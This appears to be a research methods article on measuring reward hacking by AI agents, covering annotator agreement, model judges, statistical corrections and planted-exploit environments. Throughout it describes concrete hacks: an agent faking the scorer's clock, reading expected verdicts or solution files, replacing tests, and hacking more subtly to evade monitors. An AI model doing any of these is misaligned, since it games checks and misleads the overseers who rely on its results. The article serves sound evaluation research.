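Of the 456 transcripts, 314 contained a total of 419 hacks. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the episode, and the median first success came at 76%. Researchers who estimate a hazard therefore have to decide which event marks the start of a hack. The first attempt is usually the better choice, because a failed hack has no first success.

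Even the step where a hack is first attempted can be hard to identify. In one task, the agent had to write a program that graded answers to maths problems. It submitted one that searched the running scorer for the expected verdict and returned it. The exploit ran only when the scorer loaded the file, after the agent's last step. An annotator could date the hack to the step where the agent wrote that code, but the transcript doesn't show the exploit working.

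Annotators also need more than the transcript to tell a failed hack from a successful one. For 43% of the hacks, the condition that made the hack possible fit none of the researchers' categories. In about half of those cases, the agent had relied on something in its workspace that the scorer ignored. Annotators could determine this only because the reward records and the scorer's output still existed. A countermeasure study should therefore save these files for every episode in both arms.

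### Why the corpus gives no base rate

The researchers were assembling examples of hacking, and some of the exploits were deliberately elicited, so the 69% share of hacked transcripts in the corpus does not measure how often agents hack.

The corpus is little help in estimating the underlying hack rate. For example, SkillsBench, one of the three benchmarks, contributed 55 transcripts from 23,648 runs, and 48 of those transcripts contained a hack. The hack rate on SkillsBench could therefore be anywhere from 0.2%, if all the other runs were honest, to almost 100%, if agents hacked in all of them.

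Such a collection helps researchers learn what hacks look like and test judges. To measure a reduction, researchers need to label every episode in both arms or a random sample from each. If they read only the suspicious transcripts, they can't tell how many hacks they missed in the rest.

### Ambiguous cases in METR's audit of o3

When METR looked for hacks by o3 in one suite of tasks, its researchers first inspected only the runs with unusually high scores. They found hacking in three groups of tasks, so they read every run in those groups and found far more. The first search had missed many attempts that failed, because a failed hack doesn't produce a high score.

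They also compared this method with a monitor, a language model that flagged suspicious transcripts, on runs by an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more. The monitor therefore caught two of the three hacks that the search found. If it catches two-thirds of all hacks, the four it found suggest a total of about six, one more than the five known. This estimate is based on very few hacks and assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently. If both tend to miss the less obvious hacks, the true total is higher.

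Some cases remain ambiguous even when people read every transcript. In one programming-contest task, o3 often assumed that it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the behaviour by hacking in training, but acknowledged that it was not clearly cheating. Counting it makes the most sense when a study measures an agent's inclination to hack. Someone who cares only about the finished work could reasonably leave it out, because the attempt did not affect the result.

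METR excluded another task altogether. The instructions allowed only a small set of operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Models often used forbidden operations, and the scorer often failed to detect them, which could result in very high scores. The researchers could not tell whether the models had broken the rule to score better or had forgotten it.

Forgetting is likely to be a bigger problem in long episodes, where an agent may break a rule that it read thousands of steps earlier. It also makes countermeasures harder to test. If a developer repeats the rule halfway through the episode, violations may fall either because the agent cheats less or because it remembers the rule better, and the developer can't tell which from the count of violations alone.

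In the case of the missing answers, everyone can see what the agent did and the only dispute is whether it counts as a hack, which a written rule settles. A rule may not be enough for the forbidden operations, because annotators may agree on it and still not know how to label the episode.

Some rubrics for judging coding sessions include a "tough call" flag that suits the second kind. It applies when the arguments for and against calling something a hack are about equally strong, so that if the same transcript were judged many times, the verdicts would split roughly in half. The chance that a stricter reader would object is not enough to justify the flag. This definition is useful because researchers can test it by having a flagged transcript labelled several more times and checking whether the verdicts split.

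### How often annotators agree

Two people reading the same transcript may reach different verdicts. Researchers often report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here p₀ is the share of transcripts on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

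In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers labeled whole transcripts of coding sessions. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.78 for whether a transcript contained a hack and 0.82 for the type of hack. However, a language model had written the transcripts to illustrate particular hacks, and they averaged only about 26 messages. The engineers also rejected about a fifth of the samples, more often in subjective categories such as code that games a complexity limit. Agreement on real episodes with thousands of steps is probably lower.

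People agree more often on whether a hack occurred than on what kind it was. The annotator in the *hacktrace* audit labelled 305 transcripts from written guidelines and matched the existing labels 97% of the time on whether the agent had taken a shortcut, but only 78.5% on the exact category. Many disagreements were over whether the agent had tampered with the tests or bypassed the evaluation. Such disagreements can affect hack counts, because an annotator who sees two kinds of exploit in an episode may count two hacks where another counts one.

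Percent agreement can also be the same in both arms of a study when the labels are less reliable in one. Suppose two annotators read 100 episodes without a countermeasure and 100 with it. In the first arm, each marks 10 episodes as hacked, and 8 of those are the same. In the second, each marks 5, and 3 are the same. They agree on 96% of episodes in both arms, but kappa is 0.78 in the first and 0.58 in the second, because two people agree by chance more often when they label almost everything honest. Of the episodes that either annotator marked, they agree on 8 of 12 in the first arm and 3 of 7 in the second.

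*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) provides a real example, although it compares people with a model judge. Two of the researchers labelled attempted and successful exploits separately in 400 transcripts of agents doing software-repair tasks. The agents ran under two prompts, each with and without network access. The researchers' labels matched the judge's 87.8% of the time for attempts and 82.3% for successes. With the ordinary prompt, agreement on successes was 93% when agents had network access and 70% when they did not. With a "principled" prompt, under which agents exploited less, most of the agreement came from transcripts both labelled free of exploits.

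### Why step counts are less reliable

Annotators have much more trouble agreeing on where something happened in a long transcript. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 22 computer science students to read failed agent transcripts, with a median length of 145 steps, and identify the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. This task is similar to locating a hack, although the errors were not hacks.

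In 40.3% of 310 pairs of annotations of the same transcript, the students chose exactly the same step. Allowing a margin of five steps raised agreement only to 50.3%, and a wider margin would add little because the answers in 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. These large gaps suggest that the students often disagreed about which event was decisive, not just about where it began.

Some hacks should be easier to locate, such as when an agent replaces a test file with a single command. Others are spread over many steps. Prasad and colleagues found that in episodes both of their model judges labelled as hacks, the steps the judges cited as evidence covered a median of 31% of the interaction. An annotator asked to count the hacked steps in such an episode could reasonably count only the step that submitted the result, or dozens that led up to it.

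Disagreement about where a hack occurs is another reason to prefer the episode hack rate to the step rate. Two annotators who place a hack 50 steps apart still agree that the episode contains one. Their disagreement affects a hazard estimated over blocks of several hundred steps less than it affects a count of hacked steps, but it can still move a first hack from one block to the next. Researchers who report a hazard could calculate it separately from each annotator's positions to see whether the countermeasure's estimated effect changes.

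### What to do with doubtful episodes

Suppose a study has 100 episodes in each arm. Annotators find clear hacks in 10 episodes without the countermeasure and 5 with it. They are unsure about another 6 without it and 9 with it. The size of the reduction depends heavily on how the researchers treat the doubtful episodes.

| Doubtful episodes | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure | Reduction in the rate |
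|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as honest | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 50% |
| Excluded | 10 of 94 | 5 of 91 | 48% |
| Counted as half a hack each | 13 of 100 | 9.5 of 100 | 27% |
| Counted as hacks | 16 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 12.5% |

Excluding the doubtful episodes gives almost the same answer as calling them all honest, and it hides that there were more of them with the countermeasure. Exclusion makes sense when the aim is to build a set of reliable examples rather than to estimate how often something happens, and two studies have used it that way. *OSReward* (2026), which tests how well models judge whether computer-use agents completed their tasks, had three people label each transcript and discarded those with quality problems instead of forcing a label. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 transcripts for reasons such as unresolved ambiguity.

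Excluding a whole task, as METR did, is also safer than excluding individual episodes, because removing episodes one at a time can take more hacks out of one arm than the other. Removing a task takes the same set of attempts out of both arms, although the results then no longer apply to tasks of that kind.

Grading the doubtful episodes keeps more information. If several annotators read each one, the share who call it a hack can serve as its weight. Suppose that share averages one-third in the 6 doubtful episodes without the countermeasure and two-thirds in the 9 with it. Adding these weights to the clear hacks gives totals of 12 without the countermeasure and 11 with it, so the apparent reduction almost disappears.

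But a grade should measure only one thing. Desai and colleagues' suspicion score rises with the stage a hack reaches, so 0.3 means roughly that the agent probed, not that there is a 30% chance it shipped an exploit. Averaging such scores would treat three episodes of probing as about equal to one shipped bypass. Annotators can avoid this by recording the stage and their confidence separately.

Researchers can also report bounds, which require no guess about the doubtful episodes. In the example, between 10 and 16 episodes were hacked without the countermeasure, and between 5 and 14 with it. At best, the countermeasure reduced the hack rate by 11 percentage points, from 16% to 5%. At worst, it increased the rate by 4 points, from 10% to 14%. The bounds describe only these 200 episodes, and random variation between episodes adds uncertainty.

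Such wide bounds may seem to make the study useless, but a modest assumption narrows them a lot. Let q be the share of doubtful episodes that are real hacks, and suppose it is the same in both arms. The difference in the number of hacked episodes is then

(10 + 6q) − (5 + 9q) = 5 − 3q,

which lies between 2 and 5. The countermeasure reduced hacking in these episodes whatever the value of q.

The conclusion can fail only if doubtful episodes are more likely to be real hacks in the countermeasure arm. If none of the 6 doubtful episodes without the countermeasure is a hack, at least 5 of the 9 with it would have to be hacks to cancel the reduction. If 3 of the 6 are hacks, 8 of the 9 would have to be. Such an imbalance is unlikely for many countermeasures but plausible for one that punishes the hacks a monitor catches. Subtle hacks are the kind that leave annotators unsure, and METR warns that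 a model trained with such punishment may learn to hack more subtly.

METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person, under both extreme rules for scoring cheating. The estimate is 11.3 hours if attempts involving cheating count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, according to a July 2026 article in eWeek, a technology news site. Reporting only one of these figures would have been misleading, and the higher one is beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

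### Fixing the rules and hiding the arm

Researchers who see the results before settling the rules can choose the row of the table they prefer. Writing the rubric before anyone labels the study's transcripts prevents this. The rubric should state which stage counts as a hack for the primary outcome, whether an undone hack still counts, how to label an agent's search for something that isn't there, and how to treat violations of rules the agent may have forgotten. It should also say how the analysis will handle cases that are hard to judge.

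Annotators need to practice on transcripts outside the comparison, because no rubric anticipates every case. Zhang and colleagues had their annotators start with 100 transcripts and used the experience to improve how they searched the records and noted evidence. They kept the same definition of a cause and the same decision rules for the full study.

Annotators should also not know which arm a transcript comes from. Someone who expects the countermeasure to work may give its doubtful episodes the benefit of the doubt. In the example, if an annotator labelled all 9 doubtful episodes from the countermeasure arm as honest and all 6 from the other arm as hacks, the count would be 16 hacks without the countermeasure and 5 with it, the result most favourable to the countermeasure.

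To hide the arm from annotators, the researchers need to mix transcripts from both arms in random order and have the same people read both. If the countermeasure is a warning in the prompt, they also need to remove the warning and any passage where the agent repeats it. Afterwards, they can ask the annotators to guess the arm of each transcript. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the annotators probably had clues.

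Some countermeasures leave traces that researchers can't remove without making the transcript unreadable. If a developer cuts off network access, for instance, the transcript may be full of failed connections. A second group of annotators could then label only the submitted files, which may not reveal which arm they came from. These annotators would miss hacks that the agent abandoned and hacks that leave no mark on the finished work, such as copied answers. But their count of exploits in those files would show whether the first group's result depended on knowing the arm.

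## Transcripts labelled by models: the cost of human labels, judge errors and how to correct for them

Paying people to read every transcript is too expensive for most studies of long episodes. Researchers usually have a model judge read them all and use a smaller number of human labels to correct for its mistakes. Whether this works depends on how often the judge is wrong, how rare hacks are, and whether the judge makes the same mistakes with and without the countermeasure.

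### What a human label costs

For *OSReward*, annotators spent roughly 800 hours on 1,128 transcripts of agents using computers, or about 43 minutes per transcript. That time covers three independent readings of each transcript, a review of the 282 on which the annotators disagreed, and a further check of the hardest cases. A single reading therefore averaged less than 15 minutes. But these episodes had at most 100 steps, and annotators could replay them as a series of screenshots.

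The median HackBench transcript would take about twelve hours to read in full. A reader who skims the terminal output might need two hours. The table shows how much it would cost to have the 200 transcripts in the running example read at each speed, assuming a wage of $30 an hour for a graduate student or $100 for an experienced engineer.

| Time per transcript | Hours for 200 transcripts | Cost at $30 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
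|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes (the *OSReward* average) | 142 | $4,300 | $14,200 |
| 2 hours (skimming) | 400 | $12,000 | $40,000 |
| 12 hours (every word) | 2,400 | $72,000 | $240,000 |

In the most expensive case, one label costs $1,200, which is probably more than running the episode costs. A second independent reader would double the labelling cost.

Even well-funded organisations read only a sample of their transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, collected 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity tasks, many of them more than 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, reading that many transcripts of 10,000 words each would take about 4,260 hours. Staff read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks, then used keyword searches and a language model to look for the problems they had noticed. They later suggested that a better protocol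 would sample transcripts so as to put statistical bounds on how common each problem is.

A model judge is far cheaper than a human labeller. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 can judge a transcript of about 10,000 tokens for one cent. The median HackBench transcript has roughly 265,000 tokens, assuming four characters per token, so judging it would cost 27 cents at the same price per token. Judging all 200 transcripts would cost about $50.

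### How well judges detect hacks

To correct for a judge's errors, researchers need to know its sensitivity (the share of hacked episodes it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of honest episodes it flags). To measure both, they need transcripts of hacked and honest episodes with labels that people have checked.

MALT, a dataset from METR, has 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. METR gave each model judge the transcript in chunks, repeating the first five messages each time so that the judge knew the task, and asked for a suspicion score from 0 to 10. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best judges caught 80% to 90% of the bad behaviour they were looking for, with a rate of 87% for reward hacking.

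That 87% is less certain than you would expect from the size of the dataset, because only 103 of the transcripts contain reward hacking that METR did not prompt. With about 100 hacks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 92%. Most of the other reviewed transcripts with bad behaviour come from models that METR told to underperform on purpose.

METR reported these results only for reviewed transcripts. It presumed another 8,229 to be honest but estimated that about 6% of those labels were wrong. If all the mislabelled transcripts contained hacks, a perfect judge would flag about 6% of the set, and those correct flags would count as false positives. Researchers can easily make this mistake when they measure a judge's false positive rate on episodes that nobody has read.

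Some of the missed hacks were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program faster, replaced the scorer's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the true speed. In a code comment, the agent called this a "performance trick". The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers.

HackBench measures a harder skill, finding the exact commands that make up a hack. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged commands that are part of a hack) and recall (the share of commands in hacks that the judge flags). Li and colleagues found that the best judge, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 of 64.9, with a precision of 69.7% and a recall of 72.6%. The weakest of the eight judges had an F1 of 32.3.

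A judge could point to the wrong command and still be right that the episode contains a hack, so these scores probably understate how well judges label whole episodes. But HackBench contains no honest transcripts, so it can't be used to measure how often judges flag honest ones. It may also be missing the hardest natural hacks, because people checked only the candidates that GPT-5.6 Sol found.

The lowest detection figures come from TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues' collection of 517 short, model-written coding transcripts. GPT-5.2 had the best detection rate, 63%. The detection rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked transcripts and one for honest ones, so 63% is not the share of hacks caught. On a set with equal numbers of each, tossing a coin would score about 50%. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, so current judges may do better.

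GPT-5.2 reached 63% when it could compare several transcripts at once and 45% when it saw them one at a time. Having more honest transcripts in the group also helped. This can bias a countermeasure study if each group comes from a single arm. Groups from the arm with fewer hacks will contain more honest transcripts, so the judge may catch a larger share of the hacks in them. Mixing both arms in every group avoids this.

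Using several judges helps only a little, because they tend to be wrong about the same transcripts. In *OSReward*, where judges decided whether an agent had completed its task, a majority vote of three top judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. Rerunning a judge on the same transcripts, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

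### A detector that costs almost nothing

Checking every episode of a training run with a frontier model may still be too expensive. Belenky and colleagues trained a model with only 14 million parameters on a laptop. Their data came from Terminal Wrench, a public collection of transcripts in which agents attempt command-line tasks. In the hacked transcripts, the agents had been prompted to hack, and a language model later removed most traces of that instruction.

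At a false positive rate of 5%, the small detector caught 83% of hacks and the GPT-5.4 judge caught 71%, but the two tests used different honest transcripts. When both were tested on the same transcripts, the detector caught 91% and the judge 71%. The researchers estimate that the judge costs roughly ten thousand times as much as the detector, but they say the true ratio could be anywhere from a thousand to a hundred thousand, because they compared the cost of a laptop's electricity with the list price of a commercial model.

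The detector reads at most 4,096 tokens, about 1.5% of a median HackBench transcript, so the result may not hold for long episodes. In one test with an artificial sequence, replacing a single token raised the detector's estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%, so using it to reward or penalise an agent in training would be risky. It could be more useful for choosing which transcripts a better judge or a person should read.

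### Why a good judge misleads when hacks are rare

Suppose a judge has 85% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, close to the best results on MALT. The table shows what happens when a countermeasure halves the true hack rate.

| True hack rate | Share of episodes flagged | Apparent reduction | Flags that are real hacks, without countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 37% to 21% | 43% | 92% |
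| 10% to 5% | 13% to 9% | 31% | 65% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 5.8% to 5.4% | 7% | 15% |

When 1% of episodes contain a hack, the judge flags 0.85% of all episodes correctly and 4.95% by mistake. A countermeasure that prevented half of all hacks would halve the correct flags but leave the false alarms almost unchanged. It would seem to have little effect, because the share of episodes flagged would fall only from 5.8% to about 5.4%.

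A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the judge would miss more hacks. The threshold can also be hard to adjust, because judges rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10 in METR's tests. METR uses 5% because that produces about as many false alarms as its staff have time to check during an evaluation.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If researchers know how often the judge is wrong, they can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true rate. Let θ be the true hack rate, S the judge's sensitivity and F its false positive rate. The judge flags a share S of the hacked episodes and a share F of the honest ones, so the overall flagged rate is

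p = Sθ + F(1 − θ) = F + (S − F)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − F) / (S − F).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, developed in 1978 for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges in the same way. In the running example, the judge flags 13% of episodes without the countermeasure and 9% with it. Subtracting 5% from each and dividing by 0.80 recovers the true rates of 10% and 5%.

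The correction for a model's labelling errors can be large when events are rare. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to label 2,977 police incident logs and human reviews to correct for its errors. The correction reduced the estimated share of incidents involving mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%. For homelessness, which was rarer, the estimate fell from 9.7% to 2.9%.

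The sensitivity in the formula must refer to the same unit as the flagged rate. HackBench's 72.6% recall is for commands, so using it to correct a hack rate for episodes would be a mistake. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle transactions, acknowledges a similar mismatch in its own example and treats the result only as a rough illustration.

In one batch from the same study, the judge flagged nothing, although people found defects. The formula can't correct this, because dividing zero by the sensitivity still gives zero. A reported rate of zero is therefore weak evidence about the true rate unless people also check some of the transcripts. The formula can also give a negative rate. If the judge in the running example flagged only 3 of 100 episodes, the corrected rate would be −2.5%, which researchers would normally report as zero.

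### What the correction does to precision

Correcting the bias makes the estimate less precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance, which in the notation used here is

Var(θ̂) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m₀ + θ²S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − F)².

Here n is the number of episodes the judge labels. The researchers use human labels to estimate F from m₀ honest episodes and S from m₁ hacked ones. The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity. Dividing by (S − F)² magnifies all three, so the estimate is very uncertain when the judge is weak and S is close to F.

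With 100 episodes and a true rate of 10%, perfect labels would give a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. The estimate corrected for the judge's errors has a standard error of 4.2 points, even if the researchers know the judge's error rates exactly. If they estimate those rates from 100 honest and 50 hacked episodes, the standard error rises to 4.9 points. Almost all of that last increase comes from estimating the false positive rate, because nine in ten episodes are honest.

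Researchers should therefore label more honest episodes than hacked ones when hacks are rare. Lee and colleagues' rule for the best split gives about four honest episodes for each hacked one in this example. But as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, nobody knows which episodes are hacked before reading them. Finding 50 hacks would mean reading about 500 randomly chosen transcripts.

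With that many human labels, the researchers might do better to ignore the judge and estimate the rate from the labels alone. To estimate a rate θ with a standard error of τ, they need θ(1 − θ)/τ² labelled episodes chosen at random. For a rate of 10% and a standard error of 2 percentage points, that is 225 episodes.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge estimates the hack rate more precisely than the same number of human labels used directly, assuming the judge can label unlimited episodes. If the judge correctly labels 90% of hacked episodes and 90% of honest ones, its corrected estimate is more precise only when the true hack rate is between 17% and 83%. If it correctly labels 95% of each, the range is about 6% to 94%. At a hack rate of 1%, it would have to label about 99% of each correctly.

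The judge in the running example barely passes this test at a hack rate of 10%. At 5%, correcting for its errors would take about 69% more human labels than reading a random sample. So the correction removes the bias, but with this judge it saves no human labels in the arm where the countermeasure has worked.

### When the judge's errors differ between arms

So far we have assumed that the judge makes the same errors in both arms. A countermeasure can make this assumption false by changing how visible the remaining hacks are. For example, an agent trained not to talk about cheating may stop describing its exploits but continue to use them.

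Terminal Wrench (Belenky and colleagues) reports that its judges caught 62% of hacks at a false positive rate of 5% when they could read the agent's messages, but 44% when they saw just the commands and their output. Without the messages, the small detector's detection rate fell from 83% to 9%.

Suppose a countermeasure makes an agent stop explaining itself but doesn't affect hacking, so the true rate is 10% in both arms. Without the countermeasure, the judge's sensitivity is 62% and it flags 10.7% of episodes. With it, the sensitivity is 44% and the judge flags 8.9%. If researchers measure the judge's errors only without the countermeasure and apply the same correction to both arms, they get rates of 10% and 6.8%. They would wrongly report that the countermeasure reduced hacking by about a third.

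Researchers could hide the agent's messages from the judge in both arms. This would make the comparison fairer, but the judge would miss more reward hacks. Hiding the messages would not help if the countermeasure also changed the agent's commands, for example by teaching it to spread an exploit over many small edits.

False positives can differ too. Judges often read a long transcript in pieces, and researchers may count the episode as hacked if the judge flags any piece. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest pieces, independently of one another, it flags 4.9% of honest episodes with five pieces and 9.6% with ten. A countermeasure that only halved the length of episodes would then seem to reduce hacking.

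In an experiment on a different task, a shared correction made a judge's error worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, it was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. This happened because the judge graded the second model's answers much more accurately than the first's.

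Correcting each model's results with the judge's error rates for that model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting S − F (Youden's J, a measure of judge quality) for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. An interval for the difference that excludes zero is a strong warning against using a shared correction, though one that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe.

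In a countermeasure study, such an interval would usually be very wide. If the judge flags four of the five hacked episodes in the countermeasure arm, its sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so the researchers could not tell whether it matched the 85% in the other arm.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar gap. It corrected a model's verdicts on whether pairs of review comments made similar points, but none of the labelled pairs had two comments written by people. The study had to assume that the model's error rates were the same for such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested. A countermeasure study can avoid this kind of assumption by collecting human labels from both arms.

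### Reading the flagged episodes and a sample of the rest

Human labels are more informative if the judge's output is used to choose which transcripts people label. In two-stage labelling, the judge classifies every transcript, and people then check all the episodes it flagged and a random sample of the others. They use the sample to estimate how many hacks the judge missed.

In the running example, suppose the judge flags 13 of the 100 episodes without the countermeasure, and people read those 13 and find that 9 are hacks. They also read 29 of the other 87 episodes, chosen at random. Each of the 29 represents three unflagged episodes, so it gets a weight of 3. The estimate is 9 hacked episodes if the sample contains no hacks, and 9 + 3 = 12 if it contains one.

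The 87 actually include one hack, which has a one in three chance of being in the sample. The average estimate over many possible samples is therefore 10, which is correct, but any single estimate is wrong by 1 or 2.

With the countermeasure, the judge flags 9 episodes, of which 4 are hacks, and misses one hack among the other 91. If people read the 9 flagged transcripts and a random 30 of the other 91, the total across the two arms comes to 81 transcripts instead of 200. At $1,200 per transcript, the cost falls from $240,000 to about $97,000.

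The sampling adds a standard error of about 2 episodes to the estimated difference between the arms. If people had instead read 40 randomly chosen transcripts in each arm without the judge, sampling would have added about 4.6. Two-stage labelling adds less error because people read all the flagged episodes, which include most of the hacks.

The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is more accurate in one arm than in the other, as long as the human labels are right. If the countermeasure makes hacks harder for the judge to detect, more of them will be among the unflagged episodes, and the random sample of those episodes will include more hacks. The estimate then becomes noisier. Annotators should not know which arm a transcript came from or whether the judge flagged it.

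If people read 30 of the 91 unflagged episodes and find no hacks, the other 61 could still contain as many as seven, at 95% confidence. That is more than the difference of five that the study is trying to measure.

When the judge gives a reliable suspicion score instead of a yes or no, people can sample episodes in proportion to that score and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) combines model-assisted sampling with these weights to estimate the rate of rare violations on a platform. It warns that a judge's error rates can vary with the risk score. Error rates measured on whatever labelled examples are available may therefore be wrong for the full collection, so the examples used to check the judge should come from the same weighted sample.

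### Prediction-powered inference

If people have labelled a simple random sample of episodes, another method can still make use of the judge's verdicts on the rest. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and adjusts them for how typical the sample looks to the judge. The estimate is

θ̂ = h + λ(a − b),

where h is the share of hacks in the human-labelled sample, a is the share of all episodes that the judge flags, and b is the share of the labelled sample that it flags. The original version sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

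Suppose people read 40 of the 100 episodes run without the countermeasure and find 5 hacks, a rate of 12.5%. The judge flagged 15% of those 40 episodes but only 13% of the full 100, so the sample seems to contain a slightly higher share of hacks than the full set. Setting λ to 1 subtracts the whole 2-point difference and lowers the estimate to 10.5%. The best value of λ for this judge and hack rate is about 0.64, which gives 11.2%.

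A useless judge does little harm, because λ is then close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the one from human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen formula, however, divides by S − F, so its errors grow without limit as the judge gets worse.

PPI++ saves a smaller share of the human labels when hacks are rare. With the judge in the running example and an unlimited supply of judged episodes, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by about half at a hack rate of 10%, by 37% at 5% and by 12% at 1%.

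Researchers disagree about whether Rogan–Gladen or prediction-powered inference is better for model judges. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen because it still works when hacks are more common in the labelled set than in the episodes under study, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference was biased in their simulations of this situation. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested, but only with separate human labels for each model. Even then, most of its intervals missed the true difference when judge quality was very low.

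The two findings are compatible because they concern different sources of labels. If the only labels come from a collection such as MALT, where the share of hacks is artificial, Rogan–Gladen is the safer choice, although it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new episodes. If people can label a random sample from each arm, the hack rate in each sample matches its arm on average, and the main objection to PPI++ no longer applies. A countermeasure study that can afford human labels should therefore have people label a random sample from each arm, or use two-stage labelling.

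Confidence intervals for all these methods also have to allow for repeated attempts at the same task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had a similar problem, because many of its comment pairs came from the same paper. It repeatedly resampled whole papers with replacement and recalculated the estimate each time. A countermeasure study could resample whole tasks in the same way, keeping each task's attempts from both arms together.

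### Splitting a budget between episodes and labels

Reading transcripts and running more episodes draw on the same budget. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a budget between cheap judge scores and expensive trusted labels. At the best split, the share of the budget spent on trusted labels equals the share of the variance that comes from having few of them. In the paper's experiment, 5% of 1,000 responses had trusted labels, and the shortage of labels caused about 90% of the variance. The best share of responses to label would have been about 17%.

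For PPI++, the same reasoning gives the best ratio of labelled episodes m to all episodes n:

m/n = √[(1 − ρ²)/ρ² × cₑ/cₕ].

Here cₑ is the cost of running and judging an episode, cₕ is the cost of a human label, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example, ρ² is about 0.51 without the countermeasure and 0.37 with it.

On short tasks, where an episode might cost one cent and a label one dollar, people should read about 10% of the transcripts. If a long episode costs $200 and a label costs $1,200, they should read about 40% without the countermeasure and 53% with it. The share is higher than on short tasks because a long episode costs more relative to a label, so it makes less sense to run one and leave its transcript unread. It is higher with the countermeasure because a judge's verdicts are less informative when hacks are rarer.

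The table compares four ways to spend about $100,000 on one arm at these prices, with a true hack rate of 10%. It treats the episodes as independent and ignores the small cost of the judge.

| Method | Episodes run | Transcripts people read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything | 71 | 71 | 3.6 points |
| Random sample with PPI++ | 147 | 59 | 3.3 points |
| All flagged episodes and 26% of the rest | 160 | 57 | 2.9 points |
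| Judge alone, with error rates known exactly | 500 | 0 | 1.9 points |

Two-stage labelling is the best of the three methods that use human labels. Having people read every episode would take a budget about 50% larger to reach the same precision. PPI++ gains much less precision because people read flagged episodes no more often than unflagged ones.

Using the judge alone looks even better, but its standard error doesn't account for the possibility that the countermeasure changed the judge's error rates. In the earlier example, where the agent stopped explaining itself, the change in error rates alone shifted the estimated hack rate by 3.2 points. Running more episodes would reduce the 1.9-point standard error but not the 3.2-point shift.

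## Environments that detect hacks automatically

Labeling takes very little work when researchers build the detector into the task. The environment records an event that only a hack can cause, or that a hack makes much more likely, and a program turns the record into a label. Researchers have planted exploits and logged their use, set tasks that no honest agent can pass, compared scores on visible and hidden tests, and checked whether the agent edited the test files.

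### Planted exploits

Roth and colleagues call an environment hack-verifiable if its designer defines a set of hacks in advance and a program can detect each one with certainty. They take an existing environment and add a wrapper that every action passes through. Each planted hack is a function h of what the agent has just observed and the action a that it takes next:

h(obs, a) = 1 if the action triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise.

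If any h equals 1 at any step, the episode counts as hacked.

The text games contain four kinds of planted hack. Some games include a file that holds the solution, and others have a bug in their code. For example, one version of Wordle pads a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent can read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Averaged over 12 models, the hack rate was 34.8% for bugs, 17.5% for reading the instructions, 12.7% for solution files and 3.8% for inserting text. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of its runs.

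The hacking rate also depends on how well the designer hides the flaw. One experiment varied where the Wordle solution was stored, from a location named in the prompt to an encrypted file among decoy folders. Hacking fell as the solution became harder to find. Two models hacked in every run where the prompt gave the location and in no other runs.

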